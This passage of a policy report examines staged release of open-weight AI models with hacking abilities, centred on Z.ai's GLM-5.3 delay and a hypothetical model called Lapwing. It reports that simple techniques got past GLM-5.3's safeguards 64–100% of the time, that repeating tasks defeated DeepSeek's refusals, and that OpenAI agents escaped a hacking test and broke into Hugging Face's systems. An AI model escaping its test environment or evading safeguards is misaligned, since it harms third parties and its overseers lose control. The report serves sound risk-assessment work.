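ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names the organisations that tested the model with Z.ai, including Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms, such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The testing found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, some of them in Android, Windows and macOS. Z.ai published this total on the day it announced the model, so the flaws were found before the two-week delay.

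Much less is known about the two weeks. The model card gives no results from the safety tests and doesn't describe any change Z.ai made because of them. The scores it lists for the three hacking tests are the ones Z.ai announced on 14 August. Either the extra work left those abilities intact, or Z.ai didn't measure them again.

At launch, Z.ai described three protections: a system that screens risky requests, another that monitors the model's work, and further training that teaches the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the download. On Hugging Face, one user complained that GLM-5.3 refuses more than GLM-5.2 did, and another replied that for open-weight models "this is not an issue at all".

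Z.ai also replaced the MIT licence it had used for GLM-5.2. The new licence still lets people fine-tune the model and publish derivatives. The one added condition noze found is that companies that sell access to the model and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue, including affiliates, must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. This is an odd safety measure because it covers the largest cloud companies but not a small host with anonymous customers, and it may have more to do with competition.

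According to Axios, the company acknowledged in its announcement that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. The trusted-access programme governs only the version that Z.ai hosts, so it can't control this either.

### Tests after the weights were public

The most informative outside assessments came too late to affect the release. On 17 September, 20 days after the later of the two release dates, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September, reported tests in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic,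 which competes with Z.ai and favours restricted release, but bias alone can't easily explain rates that high.

In October the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as the strongest result Irregular had recorded from an openly available model, though weaker than those of the leading closed models.

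People began adapting the weights almost immediately. By 2 September, one set of compressed versions had 74,544 downloads. The model's page later listed 37 compressed versions but only three fine-tuned ones, so most published adaptations were meant to make the model easier to run. These figures exclude unpublished adaptations. Even when compressed, the model needs at least 217 GB of memory, according to KIberblick.

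### Safety and commercial reasons for waiting

Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later, on 4 November. The model's main safety measure, removing cybersecurity data from training, was complete before the hosted launch, so it doesn't explain the delay. Moonshot had used the same order for Kimi K3, which had been announced by mid-July, with its weights due at the end of the month.

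Alibaba opened its API for Qwen3.8-Max about ten days before releasing the weights. Z.ai's benchmark table already includes Qwen3.8-Max, so the model was probably out by the time Wagner called Z.ai's safety justification a first. If so, as far as Wagner knew, neither Alibaba nor Moonshot, with K3, had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the weights.

Developers have good commercial reasons to delay releasing a model's weights. Until the weights are public, only the developer can sell access to the model, and interest is highest then. Afterwards, other hosts can offer the same model for less. Z.ai needed the income. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who called its commercial footing "completely unsustainable". Developers also have to prepare and check the material released with the weights,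 which for GLM-5.3 included instructions for seven ways of running it, including on Chinese Ascend chips.

A company could therefore wait ten days to two weeks without being concerned about misuse, so the length of the gap is little evidence of the motive. Z.ai's delay is more plausibly a safety measure than the other two because the company gave security partners access first and tied publication to safety work. But it announced the approximate date before that work was finished, and kept to it. It didn't say what result would have made it wait longer or withhold the weights.

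Thinking Machines gave a similar reason for delaying the weights of a smaller model, Inkling-Small. In July, Axios reported that the company was previewing the model and would release the weights after testing. The company released them by the end of the month.

### Thinking Machines' stages

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on 31 July 2026, proposes a more general plan in which access widens only as evidence about the model and society's defences supports it. Access could start with a few organisations using an API, extend to monitored public use, and eventually reach open weights, with hosted fine-tuning as an intermediate stage.

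| Who gets access | Run | Change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders | Yes, hosted | No | Find and patch flaws before attackers have a similar model |
| Vetted defenders | Yes, hosted | Yes, through a fine-tuning service | Build tools that detect and block attacks |
| Vetted safety researchers | Yes | Yes, under controlled conditions | Study the model's internals, how its safeguards fail and how dangerous it could become |
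| The public, with monitoring | Yes, hosted | Only if the service allows it | Look for patterns of misuse |
| Everyone | Yes, anywhere | Yes | Use, study and adapt the model freely |

This comes closer than any of the openness scales to grading running and changing a model separately. People who have passed checks and have a purpose that requires modifying the model can do so before the public can run it. The first two purposes have precedents. Anthropic gave trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing. The team that won the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for automated cyber defence, had fine-tuned a model to find and fix flaws.

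Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning, so it gains if other developers adopt that stage. It released its own larger model, Inkling, without waiting between stages because it judged Inkling no more dangerous than open-weight models people could already get. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, and the company fine-tuned versions of it to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open-weight models give.

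Thinking Machines lists several questions it still has to answer, including how much evidence is enough, how to measure society's readiness, and what should stop a release from moving forward. It doesn't assume that every model will end up with open weights.

### Release zones

Earlier guidance from Berkeley, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), takes a similar position. It lists structured access and staged release among the controls developers should use, and advises them to offer a hosted model before releasing its weights. It also recommends that developers revisit the main risk-management steps at each major decision on whether to proceed. Under a staged plan, publishing the weights is one of those decisions, separate from the launch. Özcan and colleagues also propose tiers of openness that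 depend on demonstrated safety.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones in the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai:

- Green: the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with precautions, such as staged release, access for vetted researchers, or hosting the model while the developer decides about the weights.
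- Red: the model has crossed a line for a particular danger, such as biological threats, and the developer suspends the release.

To choose a release level for a model, a developer considers how people will deploy it, who might misuse it, what it can do after fine-tuning, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues want the developer to weigh these factors together rather than test each one separately. Because society's ability to withstand harm can improve, an unchanged model can be too dangerous to release one year and acceptable the next. The framework gives no formula for judging this and sets no minimum delay.

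When a staged release ends in a public download, a yellow model needs to have become green by that day, because the precautions that made its risk tolerable mostly stop working then. A delay achieves this only if, in the meantime, the developer makes the model safer in a way that survives fine-tuning or others strengthen their defences enough.

Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release in practice. They also say that worst-case testing with hostile fine-tuning is necessary before publishing weights. Z.ai's model card doesn't report such a test, so readers can't tell from it which zone the model belonged in. The framework cites documents from September, so it came out after the weights and describes what Z.ai, one of its co-authors, had already done.

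### The gap between open and closed models

The best open-weight models are usually some months behind the best closed ones, and a delay in publishing weights adds to this gap. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) treats the existing gap as time for defenders to prepare. They can use the strongest closed models to find and fix problems before similar abilities are available to anyone without safeguards.

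AISI measured the gap by looking for closed models that performed about as well as newer open ones. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also used simulated company networks. On one that requires a sequence of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The overall gap is four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

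The longer figure is less certain because AISI had only a few networks to test on. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly shorter. The open models were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the comparable Claude models.

AISI cautioned that it couldn't tell from its figures whether open models would keep up with the large jump in ability that closed models made in April 2026. Open models seem to have kept up. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 similar to Claude Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete exploits on its own, and GLM-5.3's weights were public less than five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

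With a gap of four to seven months, a two-week delay gives defenders 7% to 12% more time, assuming nobody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. That was a reasonable assumption for exploits in August, because Kimi K3 scored only 32.2% on ExploitBench. It becomes less safe as more companies publish strong models, and waiting for months may then make little difference.

### What two weeks can buy

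Delaying the weights helps patching most directly. Defenders with early access can search their own software for flaws, report them and install fixes. Project Glasswing participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but they had months. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Two weeks is enough for some urgent patches, though many organisations won't have installed them by then.

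A delay also gives time for testing, if outsiders get access and the developer is willing to act on their findings. Z.ai's partners had access, but the public assessments by CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular all came after the release. If the two government and company reports from September had arrived in August, Z.ai would have known how easily people could get past the safeguards while it could still act.

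Monitoring the hosted model during the delay can reveal jailbreaks and ordinary misuse, but it is unlikely to show how people will remove the safeguards. Someone who intends to do that has little reason to experiment on a monitored model when they can download the weights in two weeks. The developer therefore has to find out what fine-tuning can do by trying it.

Finally, companies running old, unpatched servers learned from the announcement roughly when anyone would be able to download a strong hacking model. A surprise release would have given them less notice, but a delay offers no further protection once the date has passed. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman wrote that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

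### What defenders lose by waiting

Z.ai argues that security tools shouldn't belong only to a few closed companies and the customers they approve. The company offers to scan open-source projects for flaws and gives some of them access to the model for defensive work. A company like Anthropic is unlikely to include maintainers of small projects among its first partners, so a long period of restricted access could leave their software exposed.

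The example people cite most is Hugging Face's experience in July, after OpenAI agents escaped from a test of hacking ability and broke into its systems. According to Axios, Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach after safeguards on leading US models stopped them from helping. Baptista and Chen also report the company's account, but describe the model as helping to defend against the attack rather than investigate it. Hugging Face has an interest in the story because its business is sharing models, but the problem is familiar. A request to analyse an attacker's code can look much like a request to write it.

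Neither report says that Hugging Face modified GLM-5.2. Hugging Face needed a model that would answer, and a closed provider could have met that need by approving security teams in advance. Such approval is little help to a team that applies during an attack. A team that already has the weights on its own machines can start at once and doesn't have to send evidence of the breach to another company, which in this case might have been the one whose agents caused it.

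Other defenders need to change the model. A hospital might want to train the model on its own network logs, which it can't send to an outside service, and that work can't start until the weights are released. A two-week delay would hardly matter, but one long enough for most organisations to patch their systems would set the hospital back several months.

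## The software checklists applied to a model release, and where they fail

A developer that hosts a model before publishing its weights has to decide what to check before each step. The research-software checklists are a good starting point because they already cover what people need to run a program and what they need to change it.

### A model that is good at coding and hacking

Suppose a company has trained a language model called Lapwing, which writes and repairs software well. The same skill lets Lapwing find security flaws in other people's programs and write working attacks that exploit some of those flaws. Hospitals and banks want to use it, and some want to fine-tune it on their own code. The company plans to host Lapwing first and decide later whether to publish the weights.

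Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was a similar case. British and American government institutes tested it together and found it the strongest open-weight model so far at offensive hacking, though well behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 helped develop exploits without refusing. The tests included ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards exploiting each of 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript.

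### Nine items from the software checklists

The table checks Lapwing against nine items from two checklists, one from The Turing Way and one by Di Cosmo and colleagues. Neither checklist was written for AI models, so the verdicts are this report's own.

| Item | Helps people to | Verdict for a model | Applied to Lapwing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | Run and change | Carries over | A code calculated from the weights file identifies it exactly; the hosted version needs a dated name |
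| Licence | Run and change | Changes meaning | The terms can allow running and forbid changing, but they won't stop a criminal |
| Dependency list | Run and change | Carries over | Software libraries, plus any base model and the training data |
| Computing environment | Run | Carries over | Needed by people who download the weights; the company supplies it for the hosted version |
| Test suite | Run and change | Changes meaning | Benchmark scores join tests with known correct results, and a high score can be a reason not to release |
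| Real use cases | Run and change | Changes meaning | Examples of repairing code are harmless, but examples of exploiting it are instructions for an attack |
| Readable documentation | Run and change | Changes meaning | It can describe how Lapwing behaves but not what each weight does |
| Contribution policy | Change | Missing | The company has no practical way to review other people's changes to the weights |
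| Support limits | Run and change | Changes meaning | The company can maintain the hosted version but can't repair downloaded copies |

The dependency list is the most useful checklist item to carry over to a model release, though it gets longer. In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners in the other G7 countries published voluntary guidance on the minimum that an AI system's list should contain. It covers models, datasets, providers and licences as well as software components, according to CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026).

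In July, CISA also published a guide to open-source software for federal agencies. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) reports that the guide advises agencies to treat a model as proprietary software of uncertain origin when they can't see how the developer trained it, even if the licence is open source. An agency that followed this advice would treat Lapwing as proprietary, even under an open licence, unless the company also disclosed its training data and methods.

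Of the checklist items, testing changes the most when applied to a model. Lapwing's developer needs ordinary software tests, for instance to check that repaired programs work, and good results on those are welcome. But a high score on ExploitBench is a warning. Under the software checklists, the company gets credit for having the tests whatever the results are, so somebody still has to decide what score would be too high, preferably before seeing it.

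Contributions are the item that is really missing. When a volunteer offers to improve a program, the maintainer can read the changed lines and ask about any that look wrong. Full fine-tuning can change billions of numbers, which nobody can review by reading. The company could test a volunteer's version of Lapwing but might miss a change in behaviour that appears only in circumstances it didn't test.

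Even so, Lapwing could do well on most of the list if the company published the weights with a clear licence, a description of the training data, installation instructions, tests and examples. None of the nine items concerns who will download the model.

### What misuse adds at each level

A developer worried about misuse needs at least five more items, and each has to be stricter when people can change the model.

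| Item | Before people can run Lapwing | Before people can change Lapwing |
|---|---|---|
| Who may have access | Selected security teams first, then anyone with an account, with identity checks for the strongest hacking functions | For hosted fine-tuning, checked customers with a stated purpose; for weights, assume everyone |
| Tests | Lapwing with its safeguards in place, including against jailbreaks | Lapwing after experts have fine-tuned it for attacks; for hosted fine-tuning, each customer's version too |
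| Monitoring | The company searches its logs for signs of attacks | For hosted fine-tuning, the same; for weights, it can only watch public derivatives and collect reports |
| Power to withdraw | The company can close accounts or switch Lapwing off | For hosted fine-tuning, it can switch off a customer's version; for weights, it must set the conditions for stopping in advance |
| Duties after an incident | Stop the misuse, warn the people affected, report it and repair the safeguard | For hosted fine-tuning, the same; for weights, warn defenders, ask hosting sites to remove dangerous copies and reconsider the next release |

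Most of these measures are familiar from the work on structured access and from Tse and colleagues. This report proposes adding them to the software checklist and setting separate requirements for running and changing a model. The duties after an incident are the least settled. Tse and colleagues say that if a model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous once its weights are public, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem. They also consider it an open question who is responsible when someone else has modified the model.

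The Turing Way lets authors skip items that don't suit their software. Skipping items would be unwise for a model release, because a strength in one item doesn't make up for a failure in another. For example, careful identity checks for the hosted version don't limit what people can do with public weights.

If Lapwing's refusals and filters stop nearly all requests for attacks, even when testers repeat them, the company can let customers run Lapwing while watching for misuse. Testers should repeat refused requests because AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the task a few times.

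Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after any major change in a model's training, architecture, tools or form of release. Publishing the weights changes the form of release, so the company has to test Lapwing again even though the model is the same. This time, its experts first remove Lapwing's refusals and train it on hacking, after which it scores 50% on ExploitBench. The company might still let a few vetted customers fine-tune Lapwing on its servers, where the company can test each version and shut it off. Before publishing the weights, it has to decide whether 50% is too high, and no software checklist can help with that decision.

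### Work that comes close to combining the two

There seems to be no published rubric that combines research-software levels with the staged release of AI models, though several papers come close.

Some papers adapt the software principles to models. *FAIR AI Models in High Energy Physics* (2022) bases its principles for models on FAIR4RS and adds that the training dataset must be FAIR too, because it is an essential part of where a model came from. *FAIR principles for AI models with a practical application* (2022) aims to maximise the impact of AI tools and make them easier for scientists to adopt and develop. *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (2026) cites the FAIR4RS work in a study of how well people can curate small and derived open models.

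Other papers start from the danger of misuse, usually in biology. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* suggests dividing research into parts and sharing each according to its risk. *Managing complexity in research data management for heterogeneous biotechnological data* notes that FAIR mostly covers the technical side of data management, and suggests deciding access to risky biotechnology data case by case. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) defines tiers, called Biosecurity Data Levels, for data that could train biological AI models. At level 0, monitoring is optional. At level 1, users need managed access, and the organisation holding the data keeps audit logs, limits the rate of requests and records what users say they intend to do.

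*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) discusses both open science and structured access for AI systems that do research by themselves. It favours a range of access levels enforced through control of computing power, since people can easily copy algorithms and data. It leaves open how scientists should arrange such collaborations.

The two subjects already overlap in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those, or about 14% of the top tools, were fully open source. The 23% and 61.5% figures aren't independent, because the study counted accessibility as part of misuse potential. In another study, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools, or about 11, had any safeguards. A laboratory that followed the advice in CODE for one of these tools could make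 the tool both more useful to other biologists and easier to misuse.

### Levels that help people and levels that limit them

Software rubrics are meant to get more people to share more code. Di Cosmo and colleagues advise against giving out software only on request, because researchers change jobs and most email requests in past studies failed. They also agree that ugly code is better than no code, and think publishers should insist on open code. For Lapwing, making people ask for the weights might be the main protection, and an untidy release could be worse than none.

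A strong preference for sharing makes sense for ordinary software. CISA's 2024 article *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons* cites an estimate that the world's open-source software cost $4.15 billion to produce and is worth $8.8 trillion. If few programs are dangerous, a rubric that always encourages sharing will seldom do harm.

The difference in purpose also affects what a developer can do after failing to meet a level. When a program falls short of a software level, its author knows what to do next, such as writing the missing tests or listing the dependencies. But if Lapwing is too dangerous for its weights to be public, the company may have no way to qualify. It might retrain Lapwing without the hacking skills, but the model would probably lose some of its coding skills too.

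People who manage software sometimes ask who should be allowed to have it. CISA's 2026 guide advises federal agencies to record whether they will publish each program they develop, share it only within the government, or withhold it for legal, security or operational reasons. Agencies can make this decision about permission without grading how well the program was prepared.

An AI developer could keep the same two records, because a single grade would hide the difference between models like these. Lapwing might have excellent documentation and tests, and its developer might let anyone run it but only 20 checked companies fine-tune it. Another model might be safe for anyone to change but so badly documented that few people manage to run it.

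### Documentation that helps the wrong people

In a software rubric, better documentation always counts in the author's favour. Solaiman and colleagues write that complete documentation makes AI models easier to study and trust, but that malicious actors can use the details in technical papers to reproduce parts of a system.

Suppose the company publishes a guide to fine-tuning Lapwing, with the best settings, the amount of data needed and the mistakes that ruin a model. The guide would save a hospital's programmers several weeks, and an attacker's programmers about as long. A report on the company's safety tests could also help attackers if it explained exactly how the experts removed the refusals.

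The company can publish some details about Lapwing and withhold others. Customers need to know what Lapwing is bad at, how the company tested it and how it scored, and little of that would help an attacker. The exact training recipe that made Lapwing better at hacking is riskier to publish, so the company could show it to outside evaluators and leave it out of the public report. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* similarly proposes sharing each part of a study according to its risk. It also stresses that tools for restricted sharing must be simple as well as secure, or researchers won't use them.

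Withholding documentation also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check a safety test properly if they don't know how the developer ran it, and a company could use security as an excuse to hide poor work. The protection is also weak, because skilled attackers can work out good training settings by trial and error. Missing instructions mainly slow down less skilled people, including honest ones. Lapwing's weights probably aren't safe to publish if their safety depends on leaving out the manual.

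### Harm to people who never used the model

A user who can't install a program loses a few hours. More serious failures can affect other people, for instance if a hospital relies on a script that calculates the wrong dose. But the hospital also wants the right dose, so it has good reason to read the warnings and run the tests.

CISA usefully distinguishes harms that the deployer (the person or organisation running a model) wants to cause from harms it wants to avoid. A bank that uses Lapwing to write code wants to avoid security flaws in that code. If a criminal group uses Lapwing to break into the bank, the group wants to cause harm, and the bank's customers suffer even though they never used Lapwing or agreed to its terms.

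Software checklists work well against unwanted harms, because tests, examples and a clear statement of limits help anyone who is trying to use a program correctly. They do nothing about intended harm, because an attacker will ignore a warning and may learn from an example. CISA expects malicious deployers to get around many of the protections in models, so it also recommends defences outside the model. Its main recommendation against hacking is that companies build software without the most common kinds of flaw.

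Software rubrics could consider people other than the user. *FAIR+S* (2026) keeps the requirements of FAIR and FAIR4RS and adds new ones on environmental accountability, which matters mostly to non-users because they bear most of the environmental harm from running a program. A rubric could add requirements on misuse in a similar way, but the effect would be different, because an author can reduce a program's energy use and still give it to everyone, while preventing misuse may require restricting who gets it.

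### Fixes that don't come back

Open-source software improves partly because users send their corrections back to the original project, or "upstream". CISA's guide encourages federal agencies to do this with security fixes, bug reports and documentation. The agency then doesn't have to repair each new version itself, and other users get the fix too.

Suppose a hospital notices that Lapwing often suggests an unsafe way to store passwords. In an ordinary program, the hospital might correct three lines and send them to the maintainer. With Lapwing, it could fine-tune the weights on 2,000 examples of safe password storage. The changed weights would be of limited use to the company, which has been training its own newer version. The examples would be more useful, but the hospital might not be able to share them if they came from its real systems. If it did share them, the company would still have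 to train its own model on them and check that nothing else had got worse.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, observe that developers of open models generally don't receive the user feedback and logs that developers of closed models use to improve theirs. They suggest that methods for merging models might recover some of this benefit, as in open-source software. The original developers' corrections can also fail to reach derivative models, because the people who maintain those models may not adopt them.

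It isn't clear how often people who change models report problems to the original developer. Many software users never contribute anything either, but a software maintainer, unlike a model developer, can usually check and apply a small correction in minutes, so even a few helpful users make a difference. Lapwing's company could ask people who publish derivatives to name the exact version they started from and report serious problems, but it couldn't make them do so.

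### The marginal-risk argument

The comparison so far may make publishing weights look more dangerous than it is. Kapoor and colleagues argue for measuring marginal risk, which is the danger open models add beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing tools. They propose six steps for estimating it and apply them to two dangers, the automated search for software flaws and altered sexual images of people who haven't consented. The table compares their answers on software flaws with what Lapwing's company would have to find out.

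| Step | Answer for finding software flaws in 2024 | Question for Lapwing |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups and governments looking for flaws | Who would use it, and for finding flaws or also for exploiting them? |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | How good are the models and tools that anyone can download? |
| Existing defences | Several layers of protection, and rewards for people who report flaws | How quickly do the likely victims install fixes? |
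| Evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use of open models for this | How much does Lapwing add after hostile fine-tuning? |
| Ease of defending | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Can defenders use Lapwing before attackers do? |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and invest in using them, and the balance doesn't shift much | Are these assumptions still true? |

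The existing tools included fuzzers, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see what makes it fail. Kapoor and colleagues also doubted that hosting a model would prevent much misuse of this kind, because searching for flaws is a normal part of security work and a provider can't easily tell who is doing it for a bad reason. They concluded that the marginal risk was low.

Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images. Fine-tuned open image models made it much easier to create such images of specific people, and they rated the marginal risk as considerable. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and judged the analysis incomplete in six, though those six could still be right about the danger.

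The low rating for finding software flaws is out of date. It applied to models from early 2024 and didn't cover writing malicious software, which Kapoor and colleagues said needed a separate analysis. It also depended on defenders having better tools than attackers. Defenders often still have better tools, but AISI found that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the closed ones at hacking. The method is less dated than the rating, and any developer considering the release of weights should use it.

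How much Lapwing would add depends heavily on its release date. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's comparison. If Lapwing could reach 50%, it would have added almost 18 points to that in early August 2026. By September, the weights of GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4%, were public, so Lapwing would have added nothing on this test. This comparison is rough because Lapwing's hypothetical score assumes hostile fine-tuning, while the other two models were scored without it. A fair test would fine-tune all three.

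The answer also depends on what the company compares Lapwing with. Tse and colleagues want the most intensive testing for open-weight models that are stronger than the best closed ones, and lighter measures for models well below them. Claude Mythos 5 scored 78%, so Lapwing might qualify for lighter measures even in early August. But the provider of a closed model can monitor its users and block them. An attacker who wanted to avoid monitoring would have gained a lot from Lapwing, because the best available alternative was K3.

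Another weakness of marginal risk is that small increases can add up to a large one even if each release looks acceptable, as Tse and colleagues warn. Suppose five companies in turn each published a model that scored 6 points higher than the last, starting from K3's score of about 32%. Each could say that it had added little, but together they would have raised the best public score to about 62%. A developer therefore needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison with existing models.

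Kapoor and colleagues don't present their framework as a complete way to decide on a release. It has no method for weighing risks against benefits, and it leaves out unforeseen dangers and the benefits lost by keeping a useful model closed. Keeping Lapwing closed, for example, could leave flaws in hospital software that a fine-tuned version would have found.

### Scrutiny through openness

Openness can also make a model safer. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of a meeting of more than 45 specialists that Columbia University and Mozilla held in November 2024. The paper argues that open weights let independent researchers find problems, let people in different places develop their own protections, and bring more cultures into decisions about what is safe.

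Some of this work needs more than a hosted model. François and colleagues give the example of Gemma Scope, a set of tools that Google published to help researchers break down a model's internal calculations into parts they can interpret. Some safety measurements also require the probabilities behind a model's answers, which some hosted services don't provide. And a company that runs its own copy doesn't have to worry that the provider will change the model and break the company's safety tools.

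The argument has institutional support. In July 2026, the Linux Foundation joined the chip company Nvidia and others in an alliance to develop open tools for securing AI, according to the foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). Both organisations have an interest in open models, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Open weights alone allow only part of this scrutiny. CISA says that without the training data, users have limited ability to understand or correct a model's weaknesses. Its 2026 guide says agencies should approach open-source AI differently from other open-source software, because the licences don't require enough transparency for agencies to judge whether a system is trustworthy. CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security* quotes Æva Black, a former CISA official, who praised the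 advice on unverifiable models and still considers open-source software the safest basis for public infrastructure. Lapwing's company could make its model easier to check by publishing more about the training data, whether or not it published the weights.

Researchers can also study weights that aren't public. The company could give 50 research groups access to Lapwing's weights on secure computers, which would allow most kinds of study without giving attackers a copy. But someone has to choose the groups, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that selecting experts by field can exclude people whose contributions nobody foresaw. For example, a group studying how Lapwing handles Swahili might be passed over because its work doesn't seem relevant to security, even though it could discover that the model's refusals don't work in Swahili.

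Finding a problem is also easier than fixing it in every downloaded copy. Public scrutiny helps users who install a corrected version, but no one can make a criminal install an update that restores refusals.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* acknowledges that restricting access also concentrates power and that wider access may speed up the discovery of countermeasures. Kapoor and colleagues make a related point about who decides how a model may behave. Under closed release, Lapwing's company alone would decide which security questions Lapwing answers for every hospital and bank that uses it.

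### Security tools that anyone can download

Some ordinary software is dangerous too. Security teams use Metasploit, a free program, to test whether someone could break into their systems, and criminals can use it to break into other people's. Its developers have published it with instructions for years. Better instructions help both groups, and the victims of an attack never agreed to the program's licence, so neither problem is unique to AI.

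CISA says most security specialists think that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, partly because attackers will often get them anyway. François and colleagues describe the case for open models as a natural extension of this debate. Experience with these tools is good evidence against assuming that every model with hacking skills should stay closed.

Metasploit is weaker evidence for publishing a model like Lapwing. Someone using Metasploit has to know a fair amount about networks and choose what to do at each stage. Lapwing could explain the stages, write code for an unfamiliar system and keep trying after a failure, so it would help people with less skill and let skilled people attack more targets. A weak model could help less than Metasploit already does. The claim that attackers will get the tool anyway also has to be true of the particular model, and it was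 much less true of Lapwing's level of ability in early August than in September.

Software rubrics work without questions about misuse because most research programs can't do much harm. A small model that sorts photographs of galaxies needs only the software checklist, while a program that automatically breaks into hospital networks would also need the items on misuse, even if it contained no AI.
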